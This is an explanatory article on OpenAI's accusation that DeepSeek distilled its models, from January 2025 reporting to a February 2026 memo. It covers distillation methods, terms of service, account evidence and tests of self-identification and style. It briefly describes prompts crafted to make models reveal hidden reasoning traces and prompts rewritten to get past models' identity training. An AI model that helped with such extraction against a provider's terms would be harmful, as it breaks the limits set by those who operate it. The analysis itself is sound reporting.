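# OpenAI's distillation accusations against DeepSeek, from January 2025 to the February 2026 memo

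## DeepSeek, R1 and what distillation means

In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and its investor Microsoft were investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on text that OpenAI's models had produced. Training one AI model on the outputs of another is called distillation. OpenAI made the accusation formally on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

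### The company and its models

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, China, and belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It builds large language models and publishes their weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private and sells access to those models.

The order of releases matters because a model can only learn from another that already exists. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview to ChatGPT users and to some customers of its API, the paid interface through which programs send requests to a model and receive its outputs. Before it answers, o1 writes a long step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI had taught it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens the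 behaviour that scored well. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and that o1 solved 74%.

The full version of o1 followed in December 2024. In the same month DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model without long reasoning traces, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which produces them. R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been trained on a large body of text but not yet for conversation or reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the December version of o1. A week after R1's release, US technology shares fell sharply.

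DeepSeek's claimed costs were a large part of the story, but they cover less than they seem to. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure excludes salaries and, as the report notes, earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes the further training that produced R1, which Guo and colleagues, in a later and longer version of their paper, put at 147,000 chip hours, or $294,000 at the same price. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's outputs, neither figure would include what OpenAI had spent to develop the model that produced them.

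### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The developer first collects prompts chosen for the skills the student should gain, such as competition mathematics or programming. A program sends these prompts to the teacher and stores the responses, often several for each prompt. The developer then removes wrong answers, duplicates and garbled text. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and responses, which means continuing to train an existing model on a much smaller and more carefully selected body of text than it first trained on.

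During fine-tuning the student works through each response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token the teacher wrote. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's response $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

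where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token. The teacher enters this formula only through its text. A company that distils its own model can do more, for instance train the student on the teacher's internal activations, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains. An outsider has only the outputs, but the outputs are enough, and no theft of weights is necessary.

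Developers commonly distil large models into small ones that are cheaper to run, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for doing so, as the Washington think tank CNAS notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). V3 is itself partly a distilled model, since DeepSeek trained it on outputs from an internal R1-series model some weeks before R1 became public. The dispute is over permission. OpenAI calls distillation without the consent of the teacher model's owner "adversarial distillation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, uses the same phrase for extraction that is often covert and often breaks the owner's terms. CNAS reserves it for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or a company under such an adversary's jurisdiction. In each case the phrase implies a judgment, so applying it to DeepSeek partly prejudges the dispute.

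An accusation of distillation can also mean quite different things, depending on what the student took from the teacher.

The final answer is the simplest thing to copy. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers learns their format, tone and facts, and any working the teacher shows. But for a hard mathematics problem, a bare result such as "12" reveals almost nothing about the method.

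Reasoning traces show the method a model uses to reach an answer, including its false starts and the points where it checks itself. The Frontier Model Forum ranks extracting these traces among the most urgent forms of the problem. It describes an operator who words prompts so that the teacher model writes out its reasoning, then stores the prompt, answer and trace together as one training example.

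A teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes its own attempts, and the teacher's judgments become the score in reinforcement learning or decide which attempts go into a training set. DeepSeek did this openly with its own V3. Guo and colleagues published the prompt, which gives V3 a question, a reference answer and the answer to be judged, and asks for an analysis followed by a label of correct or incorrect. Almost any model can grade easy material, but some tasks take a very capable model to judge. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact.

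These differences affect what anyone can prove. A student that copied answers or traces may reproduce the teacher's phrasing, and outsiders can look for this output evidence in the finished model. A student that received only verdicts has copied no sentences from the teacher, so the same search could easily find nothing. In either case, the teacher's owner is better placed because it can see the accounts, payments and request patterns on its own platform. Outsiders normally have to take the owner's word for this account evidence.

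### DeepSeek's own distilled models

DeepSeek's distillation of its own models is the clearest example of the technique in this affair, and nobody disputes it. Together with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had distilled from the R1 line, and Guo and colleagues described the method. The students were existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), compared with R1's 671 billion.

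For the reasoning part of the data, the researchers took prompts whose answers they could check, sampled several responses to each from an intermediate version of R1, and kept only the correct ones. They checked answers with a fixed rule where possible, such as matching a number against the known solution, and used V3 to judge some of the rest. They also dropped responses whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from data DeepSeek had already used to train V3.

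The full set holds 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. The research group Epoch AI has estimated 6.4 billion, a figure that CNAS repeats, but the lower one follows from DeepSeek's own table. Nearly half of the examples are mathematics and about a quarter are code. The set is roughly 1/3,400 the size of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in V3's initial training. Distillation of this kind redirects a model that has already learned a great deal from other text, rather than replacing that earlier learning.

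Each student went through the set two or three times and received no reinforcement learning afterwards. To find out what the teacher had contributed, Guo and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without any teacher's text, for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made over five million attempts. The table gives the average percentage of problems that each model solved in a single attempt, with R1 for comparison. MATH-500 is another set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

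| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. The gap was under three points on MATH-500, where both models scored above 90%. The distilled model had about a twentieth of R1's parameters but scored within roughly seven points of R1 on AIME. Even the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, against 9.3% for GPT-4o.

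The distilled model was cheap because someone had already paid to train the teacher, a cost the comparison leaves out. OpenAI makes more or less the same complaint, with DeepSeek as the student rather than the teacher. The distilled model also scored below R1 on all four tests, and Guo and colleagues concluded that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Nor does the result settle whether R1 itself needed a teacher, because the experiment used a model of 32 billion parameters and the same researchers found that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the size of the starting model. It failed to help their models of 7 and 16 billion parameters on AIME but worked well on much larger ones. The experiment does establish a motive for distillation, since a developer with access to a strong reasoning model's traces can use them to make a good small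 reasoning model for very little money.

### What OpenAI hides and what it forbids

DeepSeek lets anyone read R1's reasoning traces, and it released the model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. OpenAI keeps o1's raw traces private and shows users only the final answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning.

When OpenAI released o1-preview, it gave safety as one reason for hiding the model's reasoning trace from users. The company wanted to read the trace for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and it argued that this only works if the model can write down its reasoning unaltered. That meant OpenAI could not train the model to make the trace comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users a trace without that training. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage", without explaining either. The software developer Willison,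 in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on reasoning work it had invested in. That is an outsider's interpretation, but it is hard to think of another that fits as well.

Hiding the traces makes copying o1 harder but not impossible. CNAS notes that carefully built prompts can still trick American models into revealing their reasoning. The visible answers also carry some of the method. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages for users, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. In the *Fortune* article *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation', White House AI czar says*, Nolan (2025) similarly wrote that the step-by-step character of o1's answers might be enough to help train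 a rival.

OpenAI banned using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" before the dispute began. The ban appears in its terms of March 2023, in the version of December 2024, the month before R1 came out, and in the *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual users. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which govern the API, contain the same ban and also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks". They allow two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to build models that sort or classify data, as long as they do not distribute or sell those models, and may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's services. A general-purpose chatbot or reasoning model fits neither exception. The OpenAI *Services Agreement* (2025) also forbids customers to resell access to their accounts or trade API keys, which matters if a developer reaches OpenAI's models through a middleman.

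These same documents assign ownership of the output to the customer. Under their wording, the offence would be breaking a promise about how to use the text, rather than taking text that belonged to OpenAI. That promise binds only those who made it, so if DeepSeek had collected OpenAI-generated text that other people had posted on the open web, it would be hard to call that a breach of these clauses. The accusation therefore depends on DeepSeek having done something more deliberate.

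OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and its *Services Agreement* forbids access from outside the countries it lists, so DeepSeek was not supposed to be a customer. When Guo and colleagues compared R1 with o1, they copied o1's scores from official reports because its API was "challenging" to reach from mainland China. But for safety tests in the longer version of their paper, they put 1,120 questions of their own to several models, including o1, and had GPT-4o judge the responses. This was small-scale testing after R1's release and is not evidence of distillation, but it shows that DeepSeek's researchers had some way to reach OpenAI's models despite the exclusion of China.

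## The first suspicions in January 2025

Bloomberg first reported the investigation on Tuesday 28 January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Investigates DeepSeek-Tied Group’s Access to OpenAI Data*. That was eight days after DeepSeek released R1 and one day after technology shares fell. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value that Monday. Hiltzik (2025), in *OpenAI accuses China of stealing its content*, called this the largest one-day loss of any US stock. Investors feared that DeepSeek had shown how to build a leading model with far less money and far fewer chips. They had less reason to worry if DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's work, so many readers were receptive to the report.

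The suspicion itself was older than the crash. Nolan wrote that rumours of distillation had circulated since DeepSeek released V3 in December.

### The traffic that Microsoft noticed

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) relied on anonymous sources who knew about the investigation. They said that in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals "they believe may be linked to DeepSeek" taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, and that Microsoft told OpenAI. According to the sources, this activity could violate OpenAI's terms of service or indicate that the group had acted to get around OpenAI's limits on how much data it could obtain.

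Bloomberg described the taking of data as "exfiltrating", a term security specialists use for moving data out of a system without permission. Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that anyone broke into OpenAI's computers or took a model's weights, though the word can give that impression. An API exists to send text to paying customers. An earlier version of the story, which survives in South China Morning Post's *Microsoft, OpenAI investigate China’s DeepSeek over data breach*, came nearer to suggesting a break-in. It said the group may have acted to "remove" OpenAI's restrictions, where the later version says "get around". Removing a limit would mean tampering with OpenAI's systems, whereas a customer can get around one by opening several accounts. Bloomberg's note on the update mentions only a new statement from OpenAI, so the change may have been a correction or just an editor's preference.

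The account also leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it: the month, the number of accounts, the amount of data, the OpenAI model that produced the data, and why Microsoft's researchers suspected DeepSeek.

PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Took All of its Data Without Consent* (2025) reported that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen "some evidence" of distillation. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, summarising the Financial Times and Bloomberg, said that the two companies investigated the accounts and then blocked them. Windows Central's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of using data without permission, fails to see irony* said that the blocking happened in 2024 because of suspected distillation. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, drawing on the Wall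 Street Journal's reporting, listed DeepSeek among the entities that OpenAI was looking into.

On the record, OpenAI confirmed to Nolan only that it worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and revoked the access of accounts that made them. It gave no date and did not connect any particular account with DeepSeek.

If the companies did block the accounts in 2024, they suspected distillation before R1 was released. That makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the accusation to explain away an embarrassing competitor. It is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's conduct, because a provider can ban an account on suspicion, without establishing who owns it or what happened to the text afterwards.

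### How firm each statement was

Within two days, Bloomberg's sources, OpenAI and a White House adviser had all spoken about DeepSeek and distillation. Their wording differed a great deal, though readers could easily take them to be making the same claim. The adviser was David Sacks, whom President Trump had just appointed to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy. He gave an interview to Fox News on the Tuesday.

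| Who | Wording | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sources, to Bloomberg | Microsoft saw people "they believe may be linked to DeepSeek" taking data | A suspicion about who sent the requests, with no claim that anyone trained a model on the results |
| David Sacks, on Fox News | "There's substantial evidence that what DeepSeek did here is they distilled knowledge" | Treats distillation as something that happened |
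| OpenAI, to the Financial Times | "some evidence" of distillation | Claims evidence but does not describe it |
| OpenAI, in a statement that does not name DeepSeek | Chinese companies "are constantly trying to distill the models of leading U.S. AI companies" | A claim about attempts, by companies in general |
| OpenAI, in a statement that names DeepSeek | "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" | An open inquiry with no finding |

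Sacks was the firmest of them and offered the least support. Bloomberg noted that he did not detail the evidence. Nolan reported him as saying that OpenAI had it, but in the remarks newspapers quoted, he did not say whose it was or whether he had seen it. He was more careful about theft than about distillation, saying only that theft "is possible" when asked about intellectual property, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025).

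404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* quotes Sacks at greater length. He says the student model asks the parent model millions of questions and learns to "mimic the reasoning process". This fairly describes how DeepSeek used R1 to train its own small models. It doesn't fit o1 well, because customers could see only o1's answers and summaries of its hidden reasoning.

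OpenAI seems to have sharpened its wording during Wednesday 29 January. Nolan's article, published that morning in New York, quotes a statement about companies in general, in which OpenAI attributed the attempts to Chinese companies "and others". About two hours later, Bloomberg updated its story with a statement that names DeepSeek. OpenAI gave this second version to several outlets. PetaPixel quotes it from the New York Times, which had it from the spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois, and Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) printed it in full. In it, OpenAI replaced "and others" with a sentence about groups in China that were working to replicate advanced American models, and promised to share information as it learned more.

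OpenAI's "some evidence" is less specific than it looks. OpenAI told Axios that it had seen some evidence of distillation by groups based in China, which is a claim about an industry rather than one company. It named DeepSeek to the Financial Times, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*, but said only that it had some evidence the company may have done it. When Nolan asked for details of any distillation by DeepSeek, OpenAI declined to give them.

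Headline writers dropped most of these qualifications. PetaPixel's headline described DeepSeek as taking "all" of OpenAI's data, which nobody at OpenAI had alleged, and Semafor's described OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek outright.

Sacks had no real corroboration from the rest of the administration either. That Wednesday Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, attacked DeepSeek at his Senate confirmation hearing, and The Hill's *OpenAI investigating whether DeepSeek improperly obtained data* reported his remarks alongside Sacks's. But Lutnick complained that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open models and bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, neither of which involves OpenAI's outputs.

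For their Associated Press story *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, O'Brien and Chan (2025) sent questions to DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, on the Wednesday the Lunar New Year holiday began in China, and got no immediate reply. They also observed that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence.

Some outside experts were more willing to draw a conclusion. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told O'Brien and Chan that DeepSeek had harvested ChatGPT conversations for training. One of his reasons was that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This evidence comes from the chatbot's output and is unrelated to what Microsoft saw. His other reason was that DeepSeek does not publish its training data, and he thought the motive for that was obvious. This second argument is weak because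 most leading AI companies, including OpenAI, keep their training data private.

### Which model the data could have fed

Concluding from the traffic that R1 rests on OpenAI's work requires four assumptions that nobody had publicly shown to be true. The first is that the people who sent the requests worked for DeepSeek or passed the results to it. The second is that DeepSeek trained a model on those results, when it could instead have used them to compare its own models with a rival's. The third is that this model was R1 or contributed to R1. The fourth is that training on the results made a real difference to what R1 can do.

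The volume of the traffic helps a little with the second of these. A developer who only wants to compare models needs a few thousand responses, so a "large amount of data" suggests something else. It could be training, but a reseller serving many customers would also produce heavy traffic from a few accounts. No one put a figure on "large", so readers could not tell which explanation fitted better.

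Distillation also doesn't need an enormous amount of data. DeepSeek made its own distilled models with about 800,000 examples. According to *DeepSeek*, a round-up of reactions on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Alex Dimakis said that a test had needed only 17,000 samples to beat o1-preview. So even if Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts quickly, whoever ran them might already have had a useful training set, provided the text was of the right kind.

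Release dates narrow the possibilities a little. Most of these dates come from DeepSeek's API change log, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* dates R1-Lite-Preview, an early public trial of R1, to November 2024.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Could data from autumn 2024 have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| V2.5 | 5 September 2024 | No |
| R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | Only data from the first weeks of autumn |
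| V2.5-1210 | 10 December 2024 | Yes |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Yes, most easily in fine-tuning |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes, directly or through V3 |

V2.5-1210 is often left out of the discussion, but DeepSeek could plausibly have used such data to train it, since it was an improved version of an existing chat model. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on the mathematics set MATH-500 rose from 74.8% to 82.8%, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 29.2% to 34.4%. New fine-tuning data can produce gains of that size, but so can many other things, including data that DeepSeek generated with its own models.

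R1-Lite-Preview is harder to reconcile with the suspicion. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model displayed its reasoning steps and, by DeepSeek's own measurements, solved 52.5% of AIME problems against 44.6% for o1-preview. OpenAI had released o1-preview only on 12 September. If DeepSeek built R1-Lite-Preview on o1-preview's outputs, it had roughly two months to collect them, train on them and surpass o1-preview on this test. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that DeepSeek's reasoning work was already well under way when the traffic began.

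Bloomberg's sources did not say which OpenAI model the accounts were querying. OpenAI did not release the full version of o1 until December, so that model could have produced little or none of the autumn data. The other candidates are o1-preview, which only some API customers could use, and ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o.

Outputs from GPT-4o would have been useful for teaching V3 to converse and follow instructions, but they would not explain R1's long reasoning traces, because GPT-4o does not produce such traces. R1 started from V3-Base, which would not have been trained on text that DeepSeek used only to turn V3 into a chatbot. Such text could still have entered R1's training, because DeepSeek reused some of V3's fine-tuning data in training examples for the R1 line.

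In Interconnects' *RL backlog*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered the stronger possibility, that DeepSeek trained on o1's reasoning traces, and concluded that it was extremely unlikely. DeepSeek would have had to trick ChatGPT or the API into revealing the traces, reliably and on a large scale, while OpenAI was banning users who tried. Lambert doubted that anyone could have kept such an operation quiet. He also argued that a model like R1 learns best from text it has written itself, so building it from another company's traces would probably have been harder than following the recipe DeepSeek published. He thought the training curves in DeepSeek's paper showed that the recipe worked.

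Microsoft did see unusual traffic, and Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly blocked the accounts, which is an obvious objection to the first half of this. But the sources described the quantity of data and did not mention prompts designed to make o1 reveal its reasoning. If Microsoft's researchers had seen thousands of those prompts, the sources would have had every reason to say so, because it would have been the most damaging detail in the story.

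Lambert still thought it very likely that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs somewhere in training its recent models, because developers commonly distil at several stages and responses from OpenAI's chat models are an easy way to start teaching a base model to converse. His account fits the January evidence better than the one Sacks gave on television. The traffic makes it plausible that text from OpenAI's models ended up in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data, but it gives very little reason to think that R1 got its reasoning ability from o1.

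OpenAI seemed unlikely ever to prove more. Lutz Finger, a technology investor and Cornell lecturer, told O'Brien and Chan that DeepSeek had probably used distillation but that proof would be hard to find, because the practice is easy to disguise. Nolan also said that without DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would struggle to show exactly what DeepSeek had done.

### Microsoft hosts R1 and OpenAI praises it

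Microsoft began offering R1 to its own customers on Wednesday 29 January, while reporters were asking about its investigation. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) announced that the model had joined a catalogue of more than 1,800 models on its cloud service. Microsoft vouched for the model's safety, saying that R1 had gone through "rigorous red teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It also promised versions of R1's distilled models for its Copilot+ personal computers. The announcement did not mention the investigation. BGR's *Microsoft Just Added DeepSeek R1 To Azure AI Foundry And GitHub* found the move surprising given OpenAI's complaint. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, and told Hiltzik that it "has nothing to share here".

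Microsoft's own researchers had raised the alarm, so it would have been strange for the company to sell access to R1 that same week if it had clear proof that the model contained material taken from OpenAI, its most important partner. This is only limited evidence that Microsoft lacked such proof. R1's licence let Microsoft's rivals host it too, and the staff who run a model catalogue are not the ones who investigate suspicious accounts.

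OpenAI's leaders were generous at first. On Monday 27 January, Sam Altman, the chief executive, called R1 "an impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better ones, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Altman's full post, which *DeepSeek* reproduces, adds that it was invigorating to have a new competitor. The post does not suggest any wrongdoing by DeepSeek, although according to Bloomberg, Microsoft had told OpenAI about the suspicious traffic months before.

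Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on an "o1-level reasoning model" and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen thought the public reaction was overblown, especially about costs, and did not suggest that DeepSeek had copied anything. His colleagues Stephen McAleer and Noam Brown also treated R1 as a technical result. McAleer concluded that reasoning models can perform very well with little computing power, and Brown wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs and larger computing budgets complement each other.

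Chen's post is probably the best evidence in DeepSeek's favour from these weeks, because he knew how o1 worked and had no reason to flatter a rival. But he was judging only ideas, based on DeepSeek's own paper, and a laboratory can discover a training method independently and still train on some of another company's text. He also referred only to "some of the core ideas". Still, if he was right, R1 cannot simply be a copy of o1, as many readers had understood the accusation to claim.

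By the end of the week OpenAI was citing distillation as a reason to hide its models' reasoning. On 31 January, the day it released its o3-mini model, Altman said that DeepSeek had pushed the company towards showing more of that reasoning. Kevin Weil, its chief product officer, agreed that OpenAI would soon show more, but warned that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", according to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch report. Weil's remark supports Willison's guess about what OpenAI had meant by "competitive advantage" in September. It is also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the charge against DeepSeek, because the better OpenAI hid the reasoning, the less DeepSeek could have taken.

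"No, we have no plans to sue DeepSeek right now," Altman told reporters in Tokyo on 3 February, according to an Agence France-Presse report that the South China Morning Post published as *OpenAI’s Altman says ‘no plans’ to sue China’s DeepSeek*. He said that OpenAI would continue to build good products and that this would work out fine. A lawsuit would have obliged OpenAI to set out its evidence, but Altman did not give that as his reason, and there are many other possible reasons not to sue a company based in Hangzhou.

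### The charge of hypocrisy

Many commentators cared less about whether the accusation was true than about who was making it. 404 Media responded with two lines of typed laughter and called it "incredibly ironic" that a company which had gathered data from all of humankind, largely without authorisation, should object when someone did the same to it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, told Hiltzik that OpenAI may well have treated YouTube, the New York Times and countless artists and writers similarly, adding, "Karma is a bitch." Engadget recalled OpenAI's own statement that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

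OpenAI defends its own training as fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Typical examples are criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Hiltzik notes that the definition is so loose that judges usually decide case by case. *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, points out that OpenAI had already argued fair use against the New York Times, which sued it in 2023. In January 2025 that case and most similar ones were undecided.

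OpenAI can invoke fair use without contradicting its complaint against DeepSeek. It can argue that copyright law permits a developer to learn from published text, and that DeepSeek instead accepted a contract and broke it by training a competing product. Hiltzik, who enjoyed the irony of the complaint, agreed that it falls into "a somewhat different category".

But this answers only the critics who argue from copyright, and Finger argued from contracts. He told O'Brien and Chan that distillation breaks most terms of service, but that training ChatGPT on material from Forbes or the New York Times also broke those publishers' terms. A critic quoted by VOA made the same point, citing reports that OpenAI had violated other platforms' terms to obtain training data. If those reports are right, OpenAI did what it accuses DeepSeek of doing, and fair use, an exception to copyright, does not obviously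 excuse a breach of contract. OpenAI could reply that reading a public web page is a weaker form of agreement than opening a paid account. That reply has some force, but it supports a much milder complaint than the talk of theft surrounding the story.

The privacy group EPIC took a more measured position in *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*. It accepted that people and companies have good reason to worry about others taking their data to build AI models, and that these concerns deserve a hearing when raised in good faith. But it objected to OpenAI raising them, since by many accounts OpenAI had built its own models on data it had no permission to use.

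The objection affects how much sympathy OpenAI deserves, and perhaps how much help it could expect from the US government after asking for it in both of its statements. DeepSeek could still have trained on OpenAI's outputs, and Finger thought it probably had, though he also thought OpenAI was being ironic "or even hypocritical". Hiltzik asked OpenAI whether it was accusing DeepSeek of what others had accused OpenAI of doing, but the company did not respond.

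## Public tests of whether DeepSeek's models imitate OpenAI's

Anyone can question DeepSeek's models and study their answers. People began doing this as soon as V3 came out in December 2024, a month before Bloomberg reported on Microsoft's investigation. Outsiders could not examine the traffic Microsoft had noticed, so these tests were the only evidence of distillation they could check themselves.

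### DeepSeek-V3 calls itself ChatGPT

On 27 December 2024, TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* reported that V3 identified itself as ChatGPT, both in exchanges posted on X and in TechCrunch's own tests. When asked to elaborate, the model described itself as a version of GPT-4 released in 2023. TechCrunch also reported that V3 answered questions about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's.

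DeepSeek V3 would claim to be ChatGPT when asked only "What model are you?", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer collected eight answers, five naming ChatGPT and three naming DeepSeek-V3. Eight answers are too few for a reliable rate, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a much later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, still called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

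When asked what it is, a language model gives whatever answer its training text makes likely, unless its developer trains it to give a particular name or supplies one in hidden instructions. By 2024 the web held much text by and about ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of models that misidentify themselves, links one kind of confusion to general training data that mentions popular services, and DeepSeek has said that its web data contained AI-written text. V3 could therefore have picked up the name "ChatGPT" without anyone at DeepSeek querying an OpenAI model. A developer who had secretly collected ChatGPT's answers would also have had good reason to delete every sentence containing "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI", which takes only a text search.

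Other developers' models also misidentify their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) examined 41 models and found that 11 claimed the wrong developer at least once. Five of the 11, including models from the Allen Institute for AI and ByteDance, named OpenAI, and four named DeepSeek. Most of the false claims in *STEMMA* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Neowin recalls that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Few people would conclude from this that Google had distilled Wenxin.

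Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), most of them at Chinese institutions, tested the behaviour more systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They started with 50 prompts on matters such as who had developed the model and where its developers were based, and used a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompts to get past each model's training. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers contradicted the facts. Under a strict measure, which counts only false claims to be another known model or company, V3 made such claims in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers.

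Lee and colleagues treated high scores as a sign of distillation, but their own results leave room for doubt. The base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.8%, about the same as R1, while the chat version scored 8.2%. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate fell from 20.8% in the base model to 0.1% in the chat version. One would expect this if base models absorb other chatbots' names from the web and later training teaches them their own. In that case, V3's score mainly shows that DeepSeek put little effort into teaching V3 its name. Some of the prompts were also leading. When the researchers counted only answers that named another identity when the prompt contained no such keywords, V3's rate fell to 7% and R1's to 5%.

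A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled from another. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, mostly answered that it came from Microsoft, or from Microsoft and OpenAI together. Tian found that one line of hidden instructions could make every substitute model in the experiment claim to be a different model, and called self-reports "useless in either direction". V3 also claimed to be GPT-4, and copying GPT-4 would not explain R1's reasoning.

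### How closely the writing matches

Several groups have trained classifiers to recognise a model's style, which is harder to fake than a name. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model, and it identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the choice was only between GPT-4o and V3, accuracy was 97.2%, the lowest for any of the ten possible pairs, but by only half a point.

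V3 does not write exactly like GPT-4o, but that is not good evidence against distillation, because a model trained on another's outputs does not always end up writing like it. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models in which one is known to have learned from the other. Its classifier told the two models in each pair apart with 75%, 78% and 99.6% accuracy.

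A second experiment by Sun and colleagues measured how closely the models resemble one another. They added Phi-4 to the five models, left out each of the six in turn, trained a classifier on the other five, and had it assign the omitted model's answers to one of those five. The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT, 76.0% of V3's to Phi-4, and most of Phi-4's to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. V3 therefore writes rather like Phi-4, which learned from large amounts of AI-generated text, but on this test Grok-2, from the American company xAI, looked more like ChatGPT than V3 did.

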